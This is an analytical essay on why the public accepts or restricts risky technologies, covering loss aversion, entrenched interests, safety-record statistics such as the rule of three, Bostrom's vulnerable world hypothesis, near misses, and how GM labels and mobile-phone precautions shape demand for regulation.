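Suppose a person values a technology's benefit at *B* and its harm at *H*, in the same units, and weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains.

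- If the technology already exists, a ban takes away the benefit, which is a loss, and ends the harm, which is a gain. She supports the ban if *H* > λ*B*.
- If the technology is new, blocking it means going without the benefit and avoiding the harm, which would have been a loss. She supports blocking it if λ*H* > *B*.

Suppose the benefit is 60, the harm is 50 and λ is 2. She keeps the technology if it already exists, because losing the benefit counts as 120 and the harm counts as only 50. She blocks it if it is new, because the harm then counts as 100 and the benefit as only 60. With the same benefit and λ, she is just as inconsistent about any harm between 30 and 120, where her answer depends only on whether the technology already exists.

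This calculation fits road deaths better than catastrophes. Road deaths are already part of life, so ending them would be a gain. A reactor disaster that has not happened is a possible loss, even if the reactor is 40 years old, so she counts both the reactor's benefit and its harm as losses and supports a ban if *H* > *B*. She is now inconsistent only for harms between 30 and 60. Loss aversion should therefore protect an old technology much better against complaints about its everyday harms than against fear of a rare disaster.

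People must also notice what they would lose. The prospect of a loss did not stop Italy from giving up four reactors it had already built. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from a gas plant, so a household whose lights stay on has little reason to feel it has lost anything when a reactor closes. Every driver would immediately notice a ban on cars. No study seems to have directly tested loss aversion for a technology that could cause a catastrophe.

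### Workers, firms and users with a stake

A technology can become hard to restrict even if nobody's opinion of it improves. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma about when to act. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

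*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, reviews Collingridge's account of how technologies become entrenched. He studied nuclear power, high-rise building systems, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and expected entrenchment to be worst for technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. In one of his examples, planners assume that demand for electricity will grow and build extra power stations to avoid a shortage. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, and the planners conclude that their forecast was right. The system then depends on large power stations, and decentralised supply or energy efficiency looks riskier. Collingridge also thought that experts who work for large organisations tend to be too optimistic about the technologies those organisations favour.

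People with a stake in a technology lose more if it is restricted, so they may oppose restrictions without liking the technology. A nuclear plant worker may think her reactor is dangerous and still oppose closing it because she needs the wage. A firm can lobby successfully against a rule that most of the public supports. Entrenched interests could therefore explain why a country's laws do not change even when surveys find no increase in acceptance.

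Collingridge's evidence comes from case studies, mostly of very large projects, so it does not show how often the dilemma occurs. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is much more severe for some risks than for others. Genus and Stirling add that he paid too little attention to institutions and did not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology.

Communities beside nuclear plants are a natural place to look for the effect of stakes, since they often get jobs and tax revenue from the plant. Surveys from China do not find much enthusiasm. Near the Qinshan plant, 56.6% of residents supported the use of nuclear power, but only 24.1% supported building a plant locally and 68.6% opposed it, according to *How does trust affect acceptance of a nuclear power plant (NPP)*. *Radiation knowledge and anxiety levels among residents* compares three other surveys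 in the same province:

| Survey of residents | Support the plant | Neutral or don't know | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qinshan, 2009 | 21.9% | 31.7% | 46.4% |
| Sanmen, 2011 | 31.9% | not given | not given |
| Sanmen, 2021 | 25.7% | 56.1% | 18.2% |

Opposition was much lower in 2021 than in 2009, mostly because more respondents gave neutral answers. The figures come from different plants, so the difference may have nothing to do with time. At Sanmen, support fell by about 6 points over a decade in which the plant started producing electricity. If residents got used to the reactors, most of them became indifferent rather than supportive.

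Surveys of people living near nuclear plants are hard to interpret because of self-selection. People who fear a reactor may move away or never move in, while plant workers move in because of it. Developers may also choose places where they expect little resistance. All of this should make neighbours more favourable to nuclear power than an ordinary person would become by living near a plant. The low support near the Chinese plants is therefore stronger evidence than high support would have been. *Comparing public support for nuclear and wind energy in Washington State* found that people's distance from a nuclear plant did not predict how much they supported nuclear power relative to wind.

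One reason may be that a reactor's neighbours bear much of the risk of an accident, while its electricity goes to the whole grid, so most of its past benefits have gone to people who live elsewhere.

### Faith in new technologies

People who think earlier technologies turned out well may expect the same of the next one. Smiley and Fisher reason similarly, writing that the feared risks of new technology "often fail to materialize". People may find that record persuasive whether or not it is good evidence about the next technology.

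The National Science Board's correlation between belief in science and lower perceived danger fits this idea but does not establish it. Marijn Meijers and Bastiaan Rutjens ran four experiments on a related question in *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014). Some participants read an article that described science as progressing rapidly and soon able to control environmental and health problems. Others read one that questioned this and described cancer as still insoluble and technology as able to do little for the environment, according to AXA Foundation's *Is science always the environment's best friends?*.

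The AXA Foundation reports that students who read a pessimistic article agreed more that randomness rules our lives. Students who read an optimistic article were less inclined to behave in environmentally friendly ways.

The researchers' explanation is that faith in progress makes the world seem orderly, so people feel less need to act themselves. The same feeling might weaken demand for restrictions on a dangerous technology, but the experiments did not test that; they measured personal behaviour. The articles were also mainly about what science would soon achieve, not what it had already done.

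Past gains could also make people more cautious. Someone whose life is long and comfortable thanks to earlier technologies has more to lose in a catastrophe than someone who has gained little from them. Her gratitude for antibiotics and electricity could therefore lead her to want strict limits on anything that might destroy the society that supplies them.

### People who already use AI

AI makes it possible to compare people who already benefit from a technology with people who don't. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides 1,320 US adults by how often they had used AI in the past month:

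| June–July 2026 | Never | Up to a few times | Many times or almost daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's impact on the US to be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Expect it to be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Say government has regulated AI too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Say it has regulated AI too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users were about three times as likely as non-users to expect a positive impact, but nearly as likely to want more regulation. Given the size of the groups, the 8-point gap on regulation could be due to chance. Heavy users were also the least likely to say there was too much regulation. More of them thought the current amount was about right.

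Even the large gap in expectations may not come from using AI, because people who expect good things from AI are more likely to try it. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) gives the same warning about its own analysis of users' attitudes. The Next Web (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 51% of US adults did not use AI chatbots, and 60% of those non-users gave a lack of interest as the reason, rather than a lack of access or skill.

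A randomised trial avoids this problem. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller and colleagues (2025) put 680 people into small online discussion groups. Some groups had one of four AI tools, such as a chatbot or a tool that suggested replies, and the control groups had none. Participants answered the same questions about AI before and after three ten-minute discussions.

The chatbot made people more comfortable with AI on social media, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale compared with the control group. It had no detectable effect on their agreement that AI should be regulated (−0.003 points, with a confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.24). The other three tools had no clear effect on support for regulation either. This is the most direct evidence that using a technology can make people like it more without making them want fewer rules. But half an hour with a chatbot is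 a very small benefit, and the question about regulation mentioned only preventing misuse and ensuring ethical use, which few people would oppose. Years of dependence on AI might have a different effect, particularly on support for a ban.

Wider use of AI has not so far made the public as a whole more accepting of it. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Roman, Hannák and Christen (2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss people in early 2022 and a similar number in mid-2023, after ChatGPT launched. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in the kinds of decisions the survey described rose from 23% to 30%. In the United States, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that opinions of AI worsened while use rose. News about AI could have outweighed any effect of use, so these trends do not show that using AI makes people dislike it.

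### Technologies that stay unpopular despite wide use

If people came to approve of whatever they use every day, social media would be popular. YouGov asked 2,177 US adults in February and March 2026 how six technologies had affected society and their own lives:

| Technology | Positive for society | Positive for own life |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 77% | 72% |
| Internet | 65% | 72% |
| Smartphones | 61% | 66% |
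| Television | 56% | 55% |
| AI | 29% | 30% |
| Social media | 26% | 35% |

About 53% said that social media had been bad for society, and 43% said the same of AI. How long a technology has been around does not explain the ranking. Television, the oldest item for most households, comes fourth. Smartphones and social media spread at about the same time, but more than twice as many people thought smartphones had been good for society as thought so of social media.

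Social media is good evidence against the idea that familiarity produces approval, but weaker evidence against the idea that past benefits do, because only 35% of respondents thought it had been good for their own lives. Across the six technologies, the ones people thought had improved their own lives were mostly the ones they thought were good for society. Some of that agreement may come from the affect heuristic, since a general liking for smartphones, for example, would raise both ratings.

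Vaccines have large benefits, but these become harder to see as the disease becomes rarer. In a hypothetical country where a million children are born each year, a disease infects nearly all of them and kills one in 1,000, or about 1,000 a year. A vaccine prevents the disease but causes a serious reaction in one child in 100,000. Once almost every child is vaccinated, parents hear of about ten serious reactions a year and almost no deaths from the disease. The vaccine is still preventing about 1,000 deaths a year, but parents who have never seen the disease may think mainly of the reactions.

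This does not happen to everyone. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 survey, people still rated vaccinations almost as beneficial as surgery. Parents who refuse a vaccine also have not necessarily asked the state to ban it. Still, the example suggests that past benefits protect a technology only if people notice them and credit the technology. Car owners can see the benefit on every trip, but the benefit of a vaccine or a safety system is harder to notice because it is the absence of harm.

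The old technologies that people can rate today are a selected sample. Asbestos insulation and leaded petrol were ordinary parts of life for decades, and whole industries depended on them, but many governments eventually banned them. The bans may have been delayed because people were used to these products, didn't want to lose them and had a stake in them. If a survey mostly lists old technologies that proved worth keeping, people will rate old technologies highly even if they have no bias towards them.

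Smiley and Fisher partly avoided this problem. Klement reports in *Good old times, innovation edition* that one of their studies included obsolete inventions such as transistor radios, disposable cameras and Tamagotchis. But those disappeared because people found something better or lost interest, not because they caused deaths. A harder test would be to ask people who grew up with asbestos and leaded petrol to rate them.

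## Whether a good safety record is evidence of future safety

Faith in new technologies may come from habit or gratitude, but there is also an argument for it:

1. Past technologies have brought large net benefits.
2. The disasters that people feared from them mostly did not happen.
3. The next technology resembles them.
4. Restricting it is therefore probably a mistake.

The claim about net benefits is the easiest to defend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though he doubts the rest of the argument. He notes that the world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and that incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. But these overall figures don't show who was harmed. European ships and weapons devastated the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who had not invented them. The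 net effect of nuclear weapons is also still unknown, since they may still be used.

The claim about feared disasters is weaker, because people prevented some of them by acting on the fear. Drollette reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon points to the ozone layer as an example. Governments banned CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying it, and so avoided the worst of the damage. The ban's success is evidence in favor of restriction, so it would be a mistake to count the ozone case as a false alarm.

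### The arithmetic of a clean record

Drug regulators often have to interpret a record with no disasters. If a side effect has probability *p* in each patient, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A drug that 3,000 people took without a serious reaction could therefore still harm one person in 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment is harmless. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require companies to use the rule.

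The same rule applies to years. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is about 80 clean years. The rule gives an upper limit of about 3.7% a year:

| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of a further 100 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 90% |
| 1% | 45% | 37% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.003% |

A record of 80 years without a catastrophe is strong evidence against an annual risk of 10%. It is very weak evidence on whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%, because such a record is only about twice as likely at 0.1%. If the annual risk stays constant, the chance of a catastrophe in the next century is about 10% at the lower figure and 63% at the higher one.

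The 3.7% is only an upper limit. A common formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, 1/(*n* + 2), gives about 1.2% a year. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings* also warns that the rule of three can overstate the rates of unseen side effects.

The calculation assumes that the risk of nuclear war is the same every year and that the years are independent. But the risk was surely higher in some years than in others, and the same leaders and warning systems carry over from one year to the next, so 80 years may amount to fewer than 80 separate tests. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, show that when a risk varies, a limit of this kind applies to its average over the period. The average since 1945 is a good guide to the next century only if the next century is similar.

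Short records are much weaker evidence. Five years without an accident are consistent with an annual risk of 45% (the shortcut 3/*n* is inaccurate for so few years).

Even a long safety record may be too short when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a technology saves 100,000 lives a year but could cause a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. On expected deaths alone, it is worth having if the annual chance of the catastrophe is below 0.1%. Establishing that from the record would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Supporters therefore need other evidence, such as an analysis of how the technology could fail, and so do opponents who think the risk is higher.

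### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

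Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade. He has in mind a world much like the present one, where states cannot reliably stop every small group from committing a terrible crime, no institution can reliably make countries cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too.

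Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, any science student could have destroyed a city, and governments could hardly have confiscated all the glass. Physicists did not know in advance that making a bomb would be hard. Bostrom also describes worlds in which ordinary motives lead to catastrophe, for instance because whichever country strikes first survives, or because millions of people each do a little damage that adds up.

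If inventions were random draws from one urn, the rule of three would apply to them too. A thousand draws without a black ball would be consistent with up to 0.3% of the balls being black, and at that rate the next thousand draws would have only a 5% chance of including no black ball.

But inventions are not random draws from the urn, because scientific understanding lets people reach parts of it that were previously out of reach, where the balls may be quite unlike the earlier ones. No single explosive device made before 1940 could flatten a city. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, speaking "as an expert in explosives". *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) uses his mistake to show how poorly experience of one kind of technology can prepare an expert for another.

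Nielsen, a scientist, also answers the argument that if an easy way to cause ruin existed, someone or something would have stumbled on it by now. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, even over billions of years, but a person who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones.

This is the best reason to doubt that the next technology resembles earlier ones, but it does not show that the next technology is dangerous. If earlier inventions are poor evidence about a new kind of ball, they are poor evidence of its danger as well as its safety. The record also cannot support Bostrom's claim that humanity has "just been lucky", since an urn with no black balls would have produced the same record. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, and thinks only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

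### Records that nobody survives to read

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that people cannot infer a low risk of extinction just from the fact that their species still exists, because any observer would find that their species had survived, whether their world was safe or dangerous.

A simple example shows how much survivors might underestimate a risk. Suppose a supervolcano erupts in half of all generations, and each eruption has a 90% chance of ending life on the planet. On planets where life survives, people will find signs of an eruption in only about 1 generation in 11, because most eruptions leave no one to find the signs. They would apparently underestimate the true rate by a factor of 5.5.

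Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. If eruptions were that common, life would almost never last long, so long survival is itself evidence that they are rare. He shows that the two effects cancel out. For example, a record of 22 generations with two eruptions, neither of them fatal, is about 5,000 times more likely if the true rate is 1 in 11 generations than if it is 1 in 2. The chance of surviving two eruptions is the same at either rate, so it does not affect the comparison.

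Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth from a safe distance. She has the same geological record as people on Earth, and he sees no reason for her to draw a different conclusion from it. He expects some controversy over how to reason about chances that affect how many observers exist. Still, he seems to have the stronger argument, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had other evidence.

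Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought the bias was real but usually small. They used the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to estimate that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. They then allowed for the time a species needs to become able to study its own past. If that ability arises through a single chance step, the limits change by less than a factor of two. This is because, where extinctions are frequent, the surviving species would have developed the ability unusually early and would see only a short history. The bias becomes severe only if the step takes a very long and nearly fixed time, which the researchers find implausible.

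This dispute matters less than it may seem for most of the technologies that societies argue about. A nuclear war that killed 15% of humanity would leave billions of people to record it, so the fact that no such war is on record is real evidence. Even if Thomas is completely right, he has shown only that records of old hazards can be used as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no similar guarantee for risks our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological warfare.

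### Near misses that look like successes

People who rely on a safety record also have to decide what counts as a success. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by chance. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and differently after a failure.

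In further experiments, some participants learned about earlier near misses before choosing between a safer and a riskier option. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave both groups the same data on failures and added a final paragraph for the near-miss group only. People who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often.

Participants felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A lower estimate could have been sensible, since a system that survives a fault may be tougher than anyone thought.

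In an invented example, a part breaks on 3 of 30 rocket flights, and engineers know that each break has a one-in-two chance of destroying the rocket. All three rockets get home, which had a one-in-eight chance of happening. The record shows 30 successes, but a manager who also counts the breaks can estimate that about 5% of flights will end in disaster. Similarly, foam debris had struck space shuttles on earlier flights without destroying them, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, before a foam strike led to the loss of *Columbia* in 2003.

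How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. They found that people took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more when they saw it as one that almost happened.

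Many nuclear accidents can be interpreted either as lucky escapes or as evidence that safeguards work. In 1961 an American bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Drollette recounts that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later told officials that a nuclear explosion was averted "by the slightest margin of chance". Leaders who already believe that they have nuclear weapons under control may conclude instead that the safeguards worked.

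The number of such accidents is also uncertain. The US military has long put it at no more than 32, but in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), the journalist says the military's list is inaccurate and leaves out important events.

Tinsley has since written that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. This does not show that most near misses lead to disasters, because it leaves out the near misses that no disaster followed. The experiments also studied managers, households and drilling crews, not voters or legislators deciding whether to restrict a technology.

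### The case for a friendly world

The "friendly world hypothesis", Nielsen's name for a rough opposite of Bostrom's view, holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governments stay as weak as they are now. On this view, societies should pursue science aggressively and restrict only plainly harmful uses, as they did with leaded petrol and asbestos. Nielsen believed this for most of his life but now has doubts. He thinks the hypothesis made sense when even medium-scale destruction was very difficult, but that the science of the past hundred years has made it much less certain.

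One argument for the friendly view is that societies learn. The historian Serhii Plokhy writes of nuclear accidents that "a learning process took place in all the countries" that had them, according to Undark. If engineers correct their designs after each accident, the risk falls over time, and a calculation that assumes a constant rate will overstate the future risk. Nielsen makes the related point that fire is far less dangerous in a society with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws. The danger of a new technology likewise depends on the defences around it, and those may improve.

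Alarms can also be wrong. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. If they had abandoned the project out of fear, they would have done so over a danger that did not exist. But in 1954 weapons scientists underestimated the Castle Bravo bomb, which they expected to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in the yield calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

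Restrictions also harm people, though the victims are harder to identify. If a vaccine would save 1,000 lives a year, delaying it by ten years means 10,000 more deaths. Bostrom agrees that stopping technological development altogether would itself be a catastrophe. The past benefits of technology are therefore quite a strong argument against general suspicion of new technology, but a much weaker one against restricting a particular technology whose failures could be enormous.

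A lot depends on whether the first serious failure is small enough to learn from. Ozone loss developed over years, so scientists had time to measure it and governments had time to respond. A society would not have that time with a pathogen that spread worldwide after a single escape.

### Evidence that would favour either side

Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, since it covers all possible future technologies, but people can still find it more or less plausible as they learn more. He thinks the most important question is whether "recipes for ruin" are possible, meaning cheap and simple ways to cause a catastrophe that almost no government could control.

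For a particular technology, the useful evidence is mostly about how it fails. A good record is stronger evidence of future safety if serious faults become rarer as use grows, if investigators find that designed safeguards stopped those faults from causing a catastrophe, and if causing mass harm still requires something scarce, as a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium. It is weaker evidence if chance stopped the faults, if the money and skill needed to cause mass harm keep falling, or if new dangers arrive faster than defences against them. Another year without a catastrophe is also evidence of safety, but after 80 such years it lowers the rule-of-three limit on annual risk by less than 0.05 percentage points.

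## How existing regulation changes demand for more

Most safety records come from technologies that governments already regulate to some extent, so people rarely judge a dangerous technology in the absence of any rules. The rules in force can change how much more regulation people want, in four ways:

- Reassurance: people see that someone is supervising the technology, think it less dangerous and want fewer further rules.
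- Alarm: people take a new rule as a sign that the danger is real, since nobody would bother to regulate something harmless.
- Satisfied demand: people think the technology as dangerous as before, but now have some of the regulation they wanted and ask for less.
- Precedent: existing law decides which agency handles a new technology and whether it needs permission, often before the public has an opinion about it.

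Polls often ask only whether there should be more regulation. Existing rules can lower the share of people who say yes, either by making the technology seem less dangerous or by giving people as much regulation as they wanted. Researchers can tell these effects apart only if they also ask how dangerous people think the technology is.

### Vermont's food labels

Vermont is the only US state to have enforced a law requiring labels on genetically modified (GM) food. From 1 July 2016, manufacturers had to print a phrase such as "produced using genetic engineering" on their packages. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) combined surveys of 7,871 people in Vermont and the rest of the country, and estimated that the labels reduced opposition to GM food by 19%. Many scientific organisations had opposed mandatory labels, and the result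 contradicts a common worry that shoppers would take such labels as a warning.

| Average answer (1 to 5) | Opposition in Vermont | Concern in the rest of the US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016, after labels | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017, after labels | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

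The 19% figure is somewhat high. In the raw averages, the gap between Vermont and the rest of the country shrank by 0.28 points, about 7% of the opposition Vermont would otherwise have had. The estimate rises to 0.59 points in a model that gives Vermont and the rest of the country separate time trends. Kolodinsky and Lusk got 19% by dividing 0.59 by the level of opposition after the labels (3.08). Dividing it by the level their model implies without labels (3.67), the usual way to calculate a reduction, gives 16%.

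The effect also doesn't seem to have lasted. By March 2017 the gap was almost exactly what it had been in March 2014. The estimated fall depends entirely on an unusually wide gap in the March 2016 survey and an unusually narrow one in the November 2016 survey.

Campaigning may help explain the peak in opposition in March 2016. Kolodinsky and Lusk write that there were no campaigns to sway voters, because legislators passed the law without a referendum. But *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2021) describes state-sponsored campaigns, public consultation and grassroots activism while officials wrote the detailed rules. If these efforts raised opposition, some of the later fall may simply be their effect fading. However, Vermonters were about as likely to report seeing or seeking information on GM food after the labels appeared as before.

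Another weakness is that the two groups answered different surveys. Interviewers phoned Vermonters and asked whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients in the food supply. People elsewhere reported online how concerned they were that GM food would be a health hazard in what they ate over the next two weeks. Comparing changes removes any constant difference between the two questions, but it does not help if opposition and concern move differently over time, which they easily could. A Vermonter might stop opposing GM food because she can now avoid it, even if she thinks it is no safer than before.

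The law applied for less than a month before a federal law overrode it, but the labels stayed on packages for months. According to Adalja and colleagues, General Mills, Kellogg's and other large firms began labelling nationwide in spring 2016, though the labels were inconspicuous and few shoppers outside Vermont knew about them. If those labels also reassured people outside Vermont, the comparison understates the effect.

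Shopping data suggest that political debate over GMO labelling influenced purchases more than the labels did. *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects* (Adalja et al., 2023) found that Vermont's mandatory labels had no effect on demand. Sales of products with a voluntary "non-GMO" label had already risen while legislators were debating the law, and they also rose in states that considered a labelling law but never implemented one. The researchers attribute 36% of the take-up of new non-GMO products to differences in awareness linked to legislative activity. However, a Penn State study of Vermont's sales found that the labels may reduce purchases in the short term, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *enforced labeling on genetically engineered foods could reduce consumer purchases* (2022). Neither finding shows whether shoppers wanted the technology banned.

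### News of precautions about mobile phones

Most of the evidence for alarm concerns mobile phone radiation. Researchers have found no consistent evidence that it harms health below the official exposure limits, but many governments recommend precautions anyway. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (2005), Wiedemann and Schütz gave 246 people in Austria, mostly young, a short text stating that current limits protect the public adequately. Some participants read only that. Others also read one of three additions:

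- an international commission recommended keeping exposure as low as possible;
- many communities demanded that phone masts stay away from schools and hospitals;
- Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend a lot of time.

Participants who read about a precaution felt more threatened by "electrosmog" than those who did not, although the difference was statistically borderline for the first precaution. In a second experiment, some of the 84 participants read that local authorities wanted residents involved in choosing sites for masts. This did not clearly change how threatened they felt, but it lowered their trust that public health was protected.

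These texts are a poor test of how people react to being regulated, because none of them told Austrian readers that their own government had protected them. An Austrian who reads that Swiss limits are ten times stricter learns that her own country lacks such a strict rule, and she might reasonably worry that she is less protected than her neighbours.

Half the participants also read that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was sufficient. Oddly, this made no difference to their answers. Perhaps people infer more about a danger from what authorities do than from what scientists say, though Wiedemann and Schütz think the sentence about uncertainty may have been too weak.

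Later studies found smaller or less consistent effects. Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (*When precaution creates misunderstandings*, 2013) ran a similar experiment with 3,902 university students in nine countries, including Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. They found only partial support for the idea that news of precautions raises perceived risk, and no support for the idea that such news lowers it. Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann (*A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies*, 2019) pooled the experiments on precautions and found a small average rise in perceived risk, about a sixth of a standard deviation.

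The most recent experiments found little sign that safety advice alarms people. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 727 people in Germany and 721 in Greece about mobile phones and 5G. About half, chosen at random, read six tips for reducing their own exposure, such as keeping calls short. The tips did not make people significantly more worried in either country, and did not lower their trust in radiation authorities. In Germany, people who read the tips rated phones as more dangerous when used without precautions (3.56 on a seven-point scale, against 3.21), but not when used with them, which is a reasonable conclusion to draw from safety tips. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, a further comparison of Germany and Greece, found the same pattern.

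### Why labels and precautions might have different effects

One explanation is that a label discloses a fact, whereas a precaution implies a danger. The label "Produced using genetic engineering" gives no advice. Telling readers that exposure limits are safe and then recommending extra care seems contradictory. In *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses*, Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues describe how a reader could resolve the contradiction by deciding that the limits are not safe.

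The evidence is mostly against this, though it is plausible. In Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues' experiments, participants who read the tips rated the text as more consistent in both Germany and Greece. The experiments also included a version that explained the difference between precaution and prevention, but the explanation did not reduce perceived risk or increase trust.

Disclosures can also influence how people respond to a technology. *The signaling effect of mandatory labels on genetically engineered food* (Costanigro and Lusk, 2014) compared people who saw GM labels with people who saw unrelated decoy labels, and found little evidence that GM labels increased aversion to the technology. But *Might consumers interpret GMO labels as a warning label* (2014) found that people were willing to pay more to avoid GM ingredients when a mandatory label said food contained them than when a voluntary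 label said food did not contain them.

A better explanation may be how much choice people have. A shopper can put a labelled product back on the shelf, and a phone user can keep her calls short, but individuals can do little about a national exposure limit. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues suggest this as a reason their results differ from the older ones. After reading the tips, their participants rated their ability to protect themselves 0.7 points higher in Germany and 0.3 points higher in Greece. Kolodinsky similarly wrote of the Vermont result in The Conversation (2018) that labels may give consumers a sense of control, though she acknowledged that the study could not identify the cause.

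The choice explanation fits the phone experiments better than it fits Vermont. Shoppers there could already avoid GM ingredients by buying products with a voluntary non-GMO label, so the mandatory label added little choice. IFT's *labeling may decrease opposition to genetically engineered food* reports a different explanation from Lusk, who suggests that people saw the label on brands they already trusted and concluded that the ingredients must be all right.

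Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to read about either a personal choice or an equally strict government limit on the same hazard. Without that experiment, other differences could explain the results just as well. Only the 2005 texts used the alarming word "electrosmog", and by 2025 people had had twenty more years to get used to mobile phones. Vermont had already had a long public argument about GM food when the labels arrived, whereas some of the Austrian students may have been learning for the first time that anyone thought phone masts were dangerous.

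If the Vermont result depends on people having a choice, it is a poor guide to technologies that could cause a catastrophe, because nobody can opt out of these technologies. The rules for them are mostly like the imposed limits in the older phone experiments, and those limits slightly alarmed people.

### Demand that the law has already met

People may also want less new regulation because they have already got some. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared public opinion to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops once the room is warm. He tested the idea on US government spending, and found for instance that support for more defence spending fell after defence spending rose. Applied to regulation, the theory is:

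demand for more regulation = regulation people want − regulation already in force

Reassurance and alarm both fit this formula because they change how much regulation people want. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10, people want a level of 6, and current law provides 2. A new law then raises that to 5.

| | Regulation people want | Regulation in force | Demand for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new law | 6 | 2 | 4 |
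| After it, if views of the danger stay the same | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| After it, if the law reassures people | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| After it, if the law alarms people | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| After it, if the law alarms people a lot | 10 | 5 | 5 |

A law increases demand for further rules only if it raises the amount of regulation people want by more than the amount it adds. Alarm as weak as that in the phone experiments probably would not do that. A strict law can therefore frighten people a little and still leave them less eager for another one. A symbolic law is riskier for a government that wants the issue to go away, because it may frighten people while adding almost no regulation.

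The campaign for GM labels in the United States fits the thermostat model quite well. The federal government did not require labels, although polls from 2013 to 2015 found that 89% to 93% of Americans wanted them. *Biotechnology activism is dead; long live biotechnology activism!* says this federal indifference fuelled the many attempts to pass state laws. But voters rejected labelling in Washington in 2013 and in Oregon and Colorado in 2014, so the demand found in polls may be quite shallow.

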